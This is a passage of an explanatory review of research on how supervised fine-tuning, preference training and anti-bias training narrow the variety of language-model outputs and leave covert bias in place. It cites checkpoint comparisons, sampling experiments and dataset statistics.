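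Zhang and colleagues reached 60% coverage with only four responses. Their method, negatively correlated sampling, makes an answer less likely to appear in a set that already contains a similar one. They implemented it by prompting a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", so that it could take its earlier answers into account when writing the next. Coverage of security-minded answers also rose, from 30% to 53%. The prompt didn't mention tradition or security, so the models could already write such answers but rarely did by default.

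The researchers also tested whether the wider choice affects what a model can learn. They took opening prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o play a rater who always favoured one value, such as tradition. They then trained Llama models on its choices and measured how often the trained models expressed that value better than the original model did. When GPT-4o chose between independent answers, the trained models did better only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing. When it chose between negatively correlated answers, they did better about 70 to 90% of the time.

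Independent answers from one Llama model worked about as well as those from PRISM's original 21 models. Negatively correlated answers from a single model were much more useful than independent answers from 21, which fits the finding that different models resemble each other. The win rates may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the trained models. GPT-4o matched the researchers' hand labels on 86% of comparisons for traditional and secular values and 78% for the other scale.

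Zhang and colleagues used the method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. They hired its raters through a data-labelling platform, separately from the survey panel, in the same five countries. For the first message of each conversation, raters chose between three negatively correlated answers and a default one. The researchers compare it with PRISM and with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's older dataset:

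| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters in demographically balanced samples | none | 473 | 2,215 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The number of raters who judge the same prompt is as important as the total number of raters, because with ten or more judgements of one prompt, researchers can begin to see how divided people are.

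Negatively correlated sampling can reveal a majority preference that the model rarely satisfies. Suppose a reference model gives religious replies to the user's loss 4% of the time, but 60% of raters would prefer one. If raters never see a religious reply, their preference data won't directly train the model to give more of them. If they do, the amplification formula predicts that the share will rise to about 71% at β = 0.1.

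The same improvement can hurt a minority if the developer still pools the votes. If only 40% of raters prefer the religious reply, it loses most of its comparisons, and the formula predicts that its share of the model's replies will fall from 4% to less than 0.1%, even though the developer would have better evidence that many people want it. Zhang and colleagues did not test this case in their training experiment, because their simulated raters all had the same preferences.

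## Why does anti-bias training not prevent uniform outputs?

A model could go through anti-bias training and still give everyone much the same answer, for four plausible reasons. First, developers aim the training at attributes they have named, and outputs can be uniform in any other. Second, developers usually judge one answer at a time, so an acceptable answer passes however often the model repeats it. Third, other rewards may outweigh the reward for avoiding bias. Fourth, the training may change what a model states openly while leaving subtler associations in place.

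### Outputs can be uniform in ways nobody named

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, with DPO on the HH-RLHF preference data, using β = 0.1. They then asked it 100 times for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. The model kept repeating the same name, gender and family relationship. In both of the stories they print, Dr. Amelia is caring for her sick or elderly father.

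The study did not test anti-bias training, so it can't show how such training would have changed these stories. A developer who noticed the lack of men could add examples with male doctors, but the ailing father might well keep appearing in the stories because nobody had thought to check for him.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues ran a larger study of characters' gender, *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025). They asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the opening of a story about a person in a given occupation, and repeated the request 75 times per model for each of 106 occupations. Software inferred the main character's gender from their name, and agreed with hand labels on 98.8% of a sample of 3,000 stories. At least 80% of the main characters were women in 35 occupations, while men reached that share in only five.

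The order of the occupations still followed the old stereotypes. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most male to most female in each model's stories, then compared the ranking with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems and with US labour statistics. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with the statistics. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the statistics, though for GPT-4o the difference is small.

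The amplification formula shows how both patterns could arise together. Suppose a model writes about women in 90% of its stories about nurses, 40% of those about lawyers and 10% of those about carpenters. If training rewards female characters equally in every occupation, it multiplies the odds of a female character by the same factor in all three. With a factor of nine, the shares become 99%, 86% and 50%, so the order stays the same. Stories about carpenters become more varied in gender, but those about nurses and lawyers become more uniform.

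It is uncertain whether anti-bias training caused the excess of women. Chen and colleagues suspect supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, because men were the main characters in 82% of the stories by GPT-2 XL, a model from before such training was common. But GPT-2 XL is also much smaller than GPT-4o, and its developers trained it on different text. Repeated names could also contribute, since a model that keeps calling its characters Elara or Mara will seem to favour women even if nobody trained it to.

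Training that targets gender leaves other attributes alone almost by definition. These studies don't show how much of the repetition would remain if a developer targeted many more attributes.

### An acceptable answer can pass every time

Most anti-bias scores, like those of an ordinary reward model, apply to one answer at a time, so they don't reward a model for writing 100 different unbiased stories instead of 100 copies of one.

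Gender balance is especially hard to reward with such a score, because a story about one doctor usually has to make the doctor a man or a woman. If the score rates both equally, it has no effect on the balance, and the raters' other preferences determine it. If the score gives women a small bonus to offset an old stereotype, a small β can make nearly all the doctors women. To reward an even mixture directly, the developer would have to score many stories together, much as Chen and colleagues had to collect 75 stories per occupation to see the imbalance.

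A political question is different because one answer can cover both sides. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the words "Abortion access in America should be". The model called the topic complex and sensitive, then began to list arguments for and against. That answer would pass a test for political slant even if the model gave it word for word to a million people.

This explanation is based on how the scores work, not on an experiment. It applies to any score computed from one answer at a time, but it shows only that the score doesn't encourage variety. Training could still preserve variety if the reference model gives varied answers and the KL penalty is strong.

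### Adding variety by rewriting the prompt

Some image generators get around the problem by changing the request before it reaches the image model. For DALL·E 3, released in 2023, OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts and add details, such as gender or ethnicity, about people the user had not described. A request for a doctor might become one for a South Asian woman in a white coat, and the next might become one for a Black man.

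This method affects the whole set of pictures, because it adds different details to different users' prompts. It does not retrain the image model, so the model would produce its old default doctor again if the rewriting were turned off.

The added variety is limited to the attributes the developer chose. A hundred doctors of different ethnicities could all be young, smiling and standing in the same bright corridor with a stethoscope around their necks. If a language model picks the details, instead of software drawing them at random from a list, the same few may keep recurring.

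Adding variety can also produce wrong answers. In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it drew German soldiers of the Second World War as racially diverse. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people, but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. A developer therefore has to decide which attributes should vary and when.

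### When other rewards are stronger

Developers usually train a model on several rewards at once. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) describes, for example, how Meta trained Llama 2 on a combination of a helpfulness score and a safety score. Training optimizes the combined reward, so the effect of a bias penalty depends on its size relative to the other rewards.

Suppose raters' general preferences put story A ahead of story B by 0.4, and a developer adds an anti-bias bonus for story B. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that tells both equally often, the amplification formula gives these results:

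| Bonus for story B | Share of answers that tell story A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 2% |

Only a bonus close to 0.4 produces a mixture of the two stories, and the right size would vary by prompt. A bonus that is too small leaves story A dominant, and one that is too large makes story B dominant. So even an anti-bias reward large enough to overcome story A's advantage can leave the outputs nearly as uniform as before.

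Developers also have reasons not to make the bonus large. *ChatGPT Based Data Augmentation for Improved Parameter-Efficient Debiasing of LLMs* (2024) reports that reducing bias during training tended to weaken the model's general language ability.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, studied how training on general preferences affects stereotyping. They fine-tuned four base models (Llama-7B and three sizes of Pythia, from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) on the preferred answers in about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model with DPO and another with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. At each stage, they prompted the models to agree or disagree with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups.

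Agreement rose from less than 40% of the statements to more than 80%. Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, before the models learned from any comparisons. The same training made the models better at recognising immoral acts. They missed 57% of them on average before training and about 40% afterwards.

Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness examples trained the models to agree with users. If so, the models' agreement with stereotypes may reflect a general tendency to agree rather than a bias toward stereotypes. Every statement in the test was a stereotype, so a model that agreed with everything would get the worst possible score.

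Some of the training data also gave raters little chance to reject a stereotype. In one example that the researchers picked out, raters compared two answers to the question of whether blonde people are really dumb. One answer began by saying that some stereotypes are well-founded, and the other began by saying that it depended on the situation. Neither answer was a clear no, so the model did not get an example of one whichever answer the rater chose.

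The experiment shows that training for general helpfulness can work against avoiding bias. It had no separate anti-bias reward, so it can't show whether other rewards would outweigh one. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is closer to an example of this, but it involved sycophancy, which is not the kind of bias that anti-bias training usually targets.

### Testing for bias without mentioning a group

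Asking a model what it thinks of Black people tests its overt bias, meaning the attitudes it expresses when someone names the group. To test for covert bias, researchers have to leave the group unnamed. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the matched-guise test from sociolinguistics. In the original test, people hear the same message in two accents or dialects and judge the speakers. Because the content is the same, differences in their judgements reflect their attitudes towards speakers of each accent or dialect.

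For language models, Hofmann and colleagues used tweets in African American English and versions of them in Standard American English. One pair differs in phrases such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The model reads one version and predicts an adjective for the person who wrote it. For each adjective t, researchers can then calculate an association score:

q(t) = average of log [P(t | African American English) / P(t | Standard American English)]

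P(t | text) is the probability the model assigns to the adjective given the text. The average covers many pairs of texts and several wordings of the question. If "lazy" is twice as probable after the African American English version, it scores about 0.69. A score of 0 means the dialect makes no difference.

The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The adjectives these models most strongly associated with African Americans were all positive when the researchers named the group in the question, and all negative when they indicated it only through dialect. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that feedback training hides racism without removing it. But they tested finished commercial models, so they could not compare the same model before and after feedback training alone.

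Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, made that comparison by training models themselves. They applied three preference-training methods, DPO, ORPO and RLOO, to the base model Llama 3 8B. In further runs, they used other preference data, trained for three times as long, or started from Mistral 7B instead. The base Llama model associated African American English with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and Standard American English with neutral ones. None of the methods changed that pattern much.

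After Llama was trained with DPO, the association scores for texts with matched meanings rose by an average of 0.175, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Almost every trait therefore moved by a similar amount towards African American English, which left the pattern across traits as it was. When the question named a racial group, the scores changed by −0.365 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.232, so overt associations moved further and less evenly.

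The contrast between rigid covert bias and flexible overt bias is weaker in some other results. When the texts in the two dialects did not have matched meanings, the spread of changes in covert bias was 0.201, nearly as large as for overt bias. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on example answers before DPO, as most developers do, the overt scores hardly changed either (−0.032 on average).

Barnhart and colleagues mostly used general data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and they note that preference data for reducing bias is scarce. They also translated about 75,000 examples into African American English, in case the models just needed more exposure to the dialect. Training on the translations shifted the scores further towards African American English, but the overall pattern persisted. These results are good evidence that ordinary preference training doesn't remove covert bias, but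 much weaker evidence about what well-designed anti-bias data could do.

### When safeguards miss the subject

Training can widen the gap between overt and covert bias. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with Meta's finished assistant. To measure overt bias, they asked each model how far it agreed with statements linking "black" to bad traits, guilt or weapons. Agreement fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the assistant. To measure covert bias, they asked each model to pair words, such as "black" and "white" with "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word half the time. The base model did so 64.1% of the time and the assistant 91.4%.

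The assistant seems not to have recognised that the implicit prompts could be about race. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the share of biased pairings fell to 38.5%. When they specified that the words were colours, the share was 93.6%, almost the same as in the original test. In a smaller Llama assistant, they replaced the internal activity for the two words with activity from a prompt that was explicitly about race, which reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%.

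Sun and colleagues infer that the assistant's safeguards work only when it represents the subject as race, which fits the idea that anti-bias training is tied to the attributes that developers name. But a model that takes "black" as a colour may pair it with "revolver" because many revolvers are black, and the 91.4% would then overstate its racial bias. This explanation is less convincing for pairings with guilt or bad traits, although "black" has negative meanings in English that don't refer to people.

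The assistant also made the same kind of pairing more consistently than the base model did. This hints at uniformity, which tests for bias rarely do. But Sun and colleagues took one fixed answer to each prompt, so their test doesn't show how much a model's answers would vary if someone repeated the question.

### Partisan structure beneath neutral answers

Tam looked for a similar gap in politics by comparing the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta made the Instruct version with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a step that selects the best of several answers, but without reinforcement learning. The results are therefore about preference training in general, and RLHF with a separate reward model might have different effects.

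In earlier work, researchers used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the Instruct model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam measured where 84 prompts, on topics from abortion to cooking a steak, fell along this direction in both the base model and the Instruct model. Scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.25 in the base model, but only from −0.01 to 0.39 in the Instruct model. The Instruct model's text was also more even. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the think tank's own voice, while the Instruct model described the foundation as conservative and listed its positions.

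Tam then identified five internal features that responded to partisan content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some of the prompts activated these features in the base model, but none did in the Instruct model. When Tam added the anti-Biden feature while the models wrote about federal diversity programmes, the base model called the programmes a joke, while the Instruct model neutrally described their aims.

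The partisan direction was still there and could affect what the model wrote. In the earlier work, pushing the Instruct model along the whole direction had made it take sides, though not always the side the researchers expected. Tam concludes that training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's ordinary answers without removing it.

That structure isn't necessarily a bias, because a model has to represent which arguments belong to which party to describe both sides fairly. Tam also derived the direction from the Instruct model, so we can't use the base model's scores to measure how left-wing or right-wing it was. Some of the narrowing may come from the format, because assistants usually receive every prompt inside the same template, which could make their internal activity more alike across subjects.

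Of the four explanations, the survival of covert associations explains the least about uniformity. A hidden association between a dialect and laziness is a slant, and a model with very varied outputs could still have it. The explanation is relevant because a model can pass an overt test by learning a suitable reply to that kind of question. The neutral list of arguments is such a reply, and the model can learn it without its other outputs becoming any more varied.

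### What anti-bias training does achieve

Anti-bias training can still succeed at its own task despite these limits. The fall from 49.6% to 8.1% in Sun and colleagues' explicit test is large, and the assistant they tested also did well on word matching when names made race clear. These changes came from Meta's training as a whole, so they can't be credited to anti-bias data alone, but they are what such data is supposed to achieve. Anti-bias training can also add variety where a model's outputs start out lopsided, as in the carpenter example, where the share of women rose from 10% to 50%.

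Anti-bias training is sometimes meant to produce one consistent answer. A model that endorsed a racist statement half the time would have more varied outputs than one that always rejected it, but the extra variety would be undesirable. Two people who describe the same symptoms in different dialects should get the same medical advice.

Consistency is also fairly easy to defend in politics. Tam's base model called Medicare for All a disaster and federal diversity programmes a good idea, so the opinion a user got depended on which subject they raised. Many people would prefer the Instruct model's summary of both sides. But a model can treat people consistently without using identical wording, making the same three arguments every time, or giving every doctor in its stories an ailing father.

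### Training with and without anti-bias data

The direct way to test whether anti-bias training affects variety is to train two copies of a model on the same data, add anti-bias examples for only one, and compare how much their answers vary. None of these studies did this. Slocum and colleagues measured variety but not the effect of anti-bias data. Barnhart and colleagues trained on different data, but they measured bias rather than variety.

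Mohammadi compared the base version of Llama-2-7B with Meta's chat version by having each generate 100 fictional customers for a coffee machine. The base model's customers were about 80% men and ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70. The chat model's customers were almost all women, were all between 28 and 35, and came from only three countries. The chat model would have scored much better on a test that measured only whether women were underrepresented.

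The chat model also varied less on a task that had little to do with bias. Mohammadi had both models continue the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The average similarity in wording between two continuations was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model.

The comparison can't establish that debiasing caused this, although the paper's subtitle calls it "the price of debiasing". The chat model had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF with rewards for both helpfulness and safety. Any of these could have narrowed its outputs, and a chat model trained without any anti-bias examples might have generated much the same customers.

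## Is preference training the cause, or another stage of training?

Mohammadi's comparison leaves open what made the chat model's fictional customers so alike. There are six main suspects.

One answer may already be the most common in the pretraining text, as the river arguably is among metaphors for time in English writing. Supervised fine-tuning may then teach the model to imitate a narrow set of example answers, and preference training may amplify whatever raters like. Many developers also train on answers that other models wrote, which may be repetitive. The last two possible causes arise when someone uses the finished model. Chat formatting, meaning the markers and stock phrases around a conversation, may make a conventional reply more likely. Sampling settings such as a low temperature make the most probable words even more frequent.

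To separate these causes, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved after each stage of training. If they test every checkpoint with the same prompts and sampling settings, a fall in variety between two checkpoints must come from the training in between. They still can't tell whether the method or the data caused the fall, because both change at each stage.

Base models are the hardest to include in a comparison. A base model may respond to a question with more questions or wander off the subject, and most measures count that as variety. Researchers can prompt it differently to get proper answers, but then its prompts differ from those given to the other models.

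### Early comparisons

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made one of the first careful comparisons of a model before and after RLHF. (Robert Kirk led this study, and Hannah Rose Kirk led the one on PRISM.) The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward model had learned from about 64,000 human comparisons collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. For each of 500 posts, the researchers sampled 16 summaries from each version of the model.

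After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradicted or implied one another, did not change meaningfully. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. This added similarity did not appear when the researchers used the same reward model only to pick the best of 16 summaries from the model before RLHF, so the reward model's scoring can't fully explain it.

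Because the two models shared the same training through supervised fine-tuning, this is good evidence that RLHF itself can reduce variety. The diversity comparison left out the base model, so it doesn't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. The effect may also depend on the task. In initial tests on general instructions, Robert Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference, perhaps because their measures suit short texts better than long ones. Strengthening the KL penalty made the summaries less varied, the opposite of what the amplification formula predicts.

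Users of the forum LessWrong debated whether RLHF made OpenAI's models repetitive, partly because of examples from a model that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared three related OpenAI models: the base model code-davinci-002; text-davinci-002, fine-tuned on highly rated samples; and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Four prompts asked for a random number, two as conversations and two as computer code. The post measured how spread out each model's next-token probabilities were, and no model's were consistently the most concentrated. On one prompt, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, but the RLHF model did not.

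A commenter objected that this measure can miss the sameness readers notice. If every story ends at a wedding party, the model may still have had many possible next words at every point along the way. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, which followed a series of models through controlled training, supports this distinction between the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of whole outputs. It reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently.

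Four prompts is also a very small sample, and OpenAI had not published the details of how it trained the three models. The post is a useful warning against blaming RLHF by default, but it is weak evidence that RLHF has no effect.

### Simulated populations

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested whether a language model could stand in for a varied group of people. In one task, the researchers asked each of 150 simulated people twice which colour they most associated with words such as "chalk" and "obligation". In a varied population, one person's two answers should be closer to each other than to other people's answers. In the other task, they asked questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. They then used a statistical model to estimate the probability that the population held more than one concept of a finch.

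The researchers created the simulated people by raising the temperature or by putting a different text before each question. Some of these texts described a person's age, home town and job. Others were unrelated Wikipedia sentences, which increased variety more than the descriptions did, even when the researchers scrambled the words.

No model was as varied as people in the colour task. In the similarity task, only a few models without preference training matched people's variety. Models with preference training were usually no more varied than their counterparts without it, although the Gemma models were sometimes an exception. In the similarity task, the probability of more than one concept was on average about 8 percentage points lower for models with preference training. Among people, that probability was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians.

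These results provide little evidence about human feedback. Murthy and colleagues tested five pairs of models, and in four of them the preference training used feedback from AI. The fifth pair was Llama 2 and its chat version, which Meta trained with RLHF, but the base model gave so many invalid answers that the researchers dropped it from both tasks. That left no comparison of a model before and after training on human preferences. In their plain-language summary, *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025), they nevertheless attribute the loss of diversity to training on "synthetic or human preferences".

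Some pairs also consisted of two models fine-tuned separately from the same base, rather than earlier and later versions of one model. Different developers fine-tuned Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr-Mistral, for example, so the two differed in the example answers they were trained on as well as in preference training.

### Picking a number at random

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026), Jang, Kim and Lee used a task that makes variety easy to measure. They asked GPT-4o 200 times to pick a number from 1 to 5, with every number equally likely, and it gave the same number 94.3% of the time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

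To measure the error, they used the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the probability that option i should have, and qᵢ is the share of calls in which the model chose it. The error is 0 for a perfect match and 0.8 if the model always chooses the same one of five equally likely options. Across five tasks, GPT-4o's average error was 0.52 when it drew one answer per call, but 0.03 when it described the whole distribution in a single call.

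Describing the distribution was easy in these tasks because the prompt stated it. A test on 100 opinion-survey questions was harder, since GPT-4o had to estimate how Americans had answered. When it described the distribution directly, its error was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when the researchers asked it to answer as 100 different people and pooled the answers. So GPT-4o could describe some of the variety in people's opinions that its individual answers did not reflect.

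Ordinary sampling settings can't explain this failure. On some targets, GPT-4o favoured one option so strongly that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, well above OpenAI's maximum of 2.

OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so Jang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of smaller open models. The average error was higher in the instruction-tuned versions, rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. Public descriptions of the Mistral model mention supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, which suggests that a model can lose this ability without RLHF.

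Not all further training has the same effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the base model trained on trillions more tokens of non-instruction data, had an error of 0.17, slightly below the base model's. The researchers therefore link the failure to training on instructions. Only their results for OLMo-2 separate the stages of that training. The error rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after a last stage of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO added almost equal amounts.

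### Two routes from one base model

A model could be bad at picking numbers and still write varied stories. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, a later model in the same series, on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics and contested questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at the same temperature and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning.

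Olmo 3's developers trained the same base model along several routes. In the Think route, the model learns to write out its reasoning before it answers, and in the Instruct route it learns to answer directly. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning to the base model without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

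| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed almost six times as much variety on the Instruct route as on the Think route, probably because the Think model had little variety left before DPO, although the preference data also differed. Because a method's effect depends on the model it is applied to, it is hard to attribute a fixed share of the lost variety to any method.

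Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, so most of the lost variety there had come from mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained. Stories have no correct answer, but an AI judge preferred those from the finished Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although they had lost 63% of their variety in meaning. RL-Zero kept nearly all of that variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's.

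The Think stories also used a much wider range of words and phrases than the base model's, even though their content was more alike. A test that counted only repeated phrases would have shown more variety after training.

Two other papers measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a text, while models wrote stories. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning reduced it more than DPO did in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model (42.3% against 20.5%), but DPO reduced it more in the 13-billion-parameter version (25.6% against 14.9%). *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) studied an open RLHF pipeline with checkpoints for both DPO and PPO, the algorithm in classic RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop in that pipeline. DPO and PPO each then lowered the branching factor from 2.35 to 2.17, or about 8%. This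 suggests that DPO results may be a fair guide to RLHF with a separate reward model, at least for stories in this pipeline.

### Supervised fine-tuning copies its examples

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss in several of these comparisons, but it doesn't have to make a model uniform. In a paper from September 2026, Skobelev, Fithian and Han, in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For a distribution p, this collision probability is

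C(p) = Σ pᵢ²

Suppose 60% of people give one answer to a survey question and 40% give another. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Two answers sampled from a model that splits 98/2 agree with probability 0.96, about 1.8 times as often. The model is too uniform if this ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han proved that the gap between people and model is limited by how well the model has learned the people's distribution:

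|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the distribution of human answers and q is the model's. If fine-tuning reduces the divergence to 0.01, their collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. With too few examples, the error can go in either direction.

The experimental results were consistent with this. The researchers fine-tuned four small assistants from the Gemma and Qwen families on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the four were typically between 1.6 and 2.9 times as repetitive as the respondents. With enough examples, all four came close to the respondents' level. On programming problems, the models started at 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level of repetition, and fine-tuning moved both the too-varied and the too-repetitive models towards that level.

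All four models had already been through instruction tuning, so the study can't show which stage had made them too uniform. It isolates the effect of adding human examples at the end. The researchers also drew the fine-tuning data from the answers they wanted the models to match, whereas a company usually wants its examples to be better than average.

Those examples often come from other models. The developers of Olmo 3 took the 2.3 million reasoning examples for the Think route from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and training on them removed 62% of the variety. The developers then started the Instruct route from the resulting model and trained it on examples from a wider mix of sources. This second round of supervised fine-tuning restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the number of sources made the difference, but the two datasets also differed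 in format and subject, so the comparison can't confirm it. Jiang and colleagues warn that models respond so similarly to open-ended requests that training on examples from several of them could still pass uniformity on to the next generation.

Supervised fine-tuning can also push a model to one side if all its examples lean that way. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday decisions between two reasonable choices, each expressing a cultural value such as individualism or collectivism. The training in each run always favoured the same value. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO with GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF with Llama 3.1. With every method, the models increasingly chose the favoured value, even on subjects the training had not covered. With supervised fine-tuning, they chose it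 on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of one pass through the data.

The methods should differ more when the data are mixed. If 60% of the example answers contain story A and 40% contain story B, a model that learns them perfectly will produce the stories in those proportions. Preference training with the same 60/40 split would push story A's share above 60%.

### Was the base model already uniform?

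Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models learn their most common answers in pretraining and that later stages only reveal and strengthen them. They first tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 on the 100 requests from the Artificial Hivemind study. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between a model's answers was already above 0.7 for most requests, and later stages raised it only modestly. The 0.7 figure is less striking than it sounds, because Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of about 0.7 even between answers that expressed different ideas.

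Their experiments with metaphors are more informative. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, 30 of which showed how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 was about the five test topics or used the images that models usually choose for them. For four of the five topics, the fine-tuned model still had a clear favourite image. These images probably came from pretraining, since the examples hadn't supplied them.

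Fortier and colleagues then added one example for each topic and trained the model again. When the example used the image the model already used most, that image appeared in 48 to 92% of its new metaphors. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers. But it did learn an implausible image for time after five to seven copies of the example, which were still under 1% of the training data. Their conclusion that supervised fine-tuning can amplify uniformity but not introduce it is therefore too strong.

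They also found that base models can repeat the same metaphor without any further training. When they asked the Llama base model to complete "Here is a metaphor about time", it compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, 87% of its metaphors used a river. With the same opening, the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their metaphors.

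A few assistant-style words can therefore make a base model's outputs much more uniform. But removing a format from a trained model may not reverse the effect. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning, on almost every task the answers were no more varied.

The results for base models are the best evidence that some uniformity comes before preference training. But they cover only five metaphor topics, and the researchers did not examine the pretraining text. Recent web text also contains many chatbot answers. If a base model has learned from these how chatbots usually respond, the metaphors it produces most often may partly reflect the preference training of earlier models.

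### How much is due to preference training?

The table gives a rough estimate, calculated from the checkpoint figures above, of how much of the combined loss from supervised fine-tuning and DPO came from DPO. The estimate for the branching factor is a range because each percentage could be relative to either the base model or the previous stage.

| Model | Measure | Share of the loss from DPO |
|---|---|---|
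| Olmo 3 Think | Differences in meaning, 15 tasks | 6% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Differences in meaning, 15 tasks | 38% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Branching factor in stories | 22–33% |
| OLMo-2 13B | Branching factor in stories | 59–63% |
| OLMo-2 | Error in random choices | 51% |

Preference training usually makes outputs more uniform, but its share of the loss of diversity in these models ranges from almost nothing to more than half. The table doesn't count uniformity that was already in the base model, so preference training's share of the total is probably smaller. All five rows come from one family of open models, and the share could be higher in models from a company that trains harder on preferences.

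There is even less evidence about human preferences in particular. The preference pairs for Olmo 3 came from other models' answers and judgements, and preference training for the usable model pairs in Murthy, Ullman and Hu's study used AI feedback. Robert Kirk and colleagues did use human comparisons and found a large effect, but only on one task, summarization.

None of these studies varied who the raters were. Dierking and colleagues came closest by reversing the preference labels on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions in some of their RLHF runs. That changes how much the simulated raters disagree, but not whose preferences the model learns. The stage-by-stage comparisons therefore can't show whether a more representative group of raters would have made the outputs more varied.

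## What can outsiders learn about a closed RLHF pipeline?

Olmo 3's developers released a copy of the model from each training stage, so researchers can compare the stages. Companies rarely do this for commercial assistants, so outsiders have to infer the training from the finished model's answers. A well-known attempt in 2022 described the answers well but misidentified the training method.

### The text-davinci-002 correction

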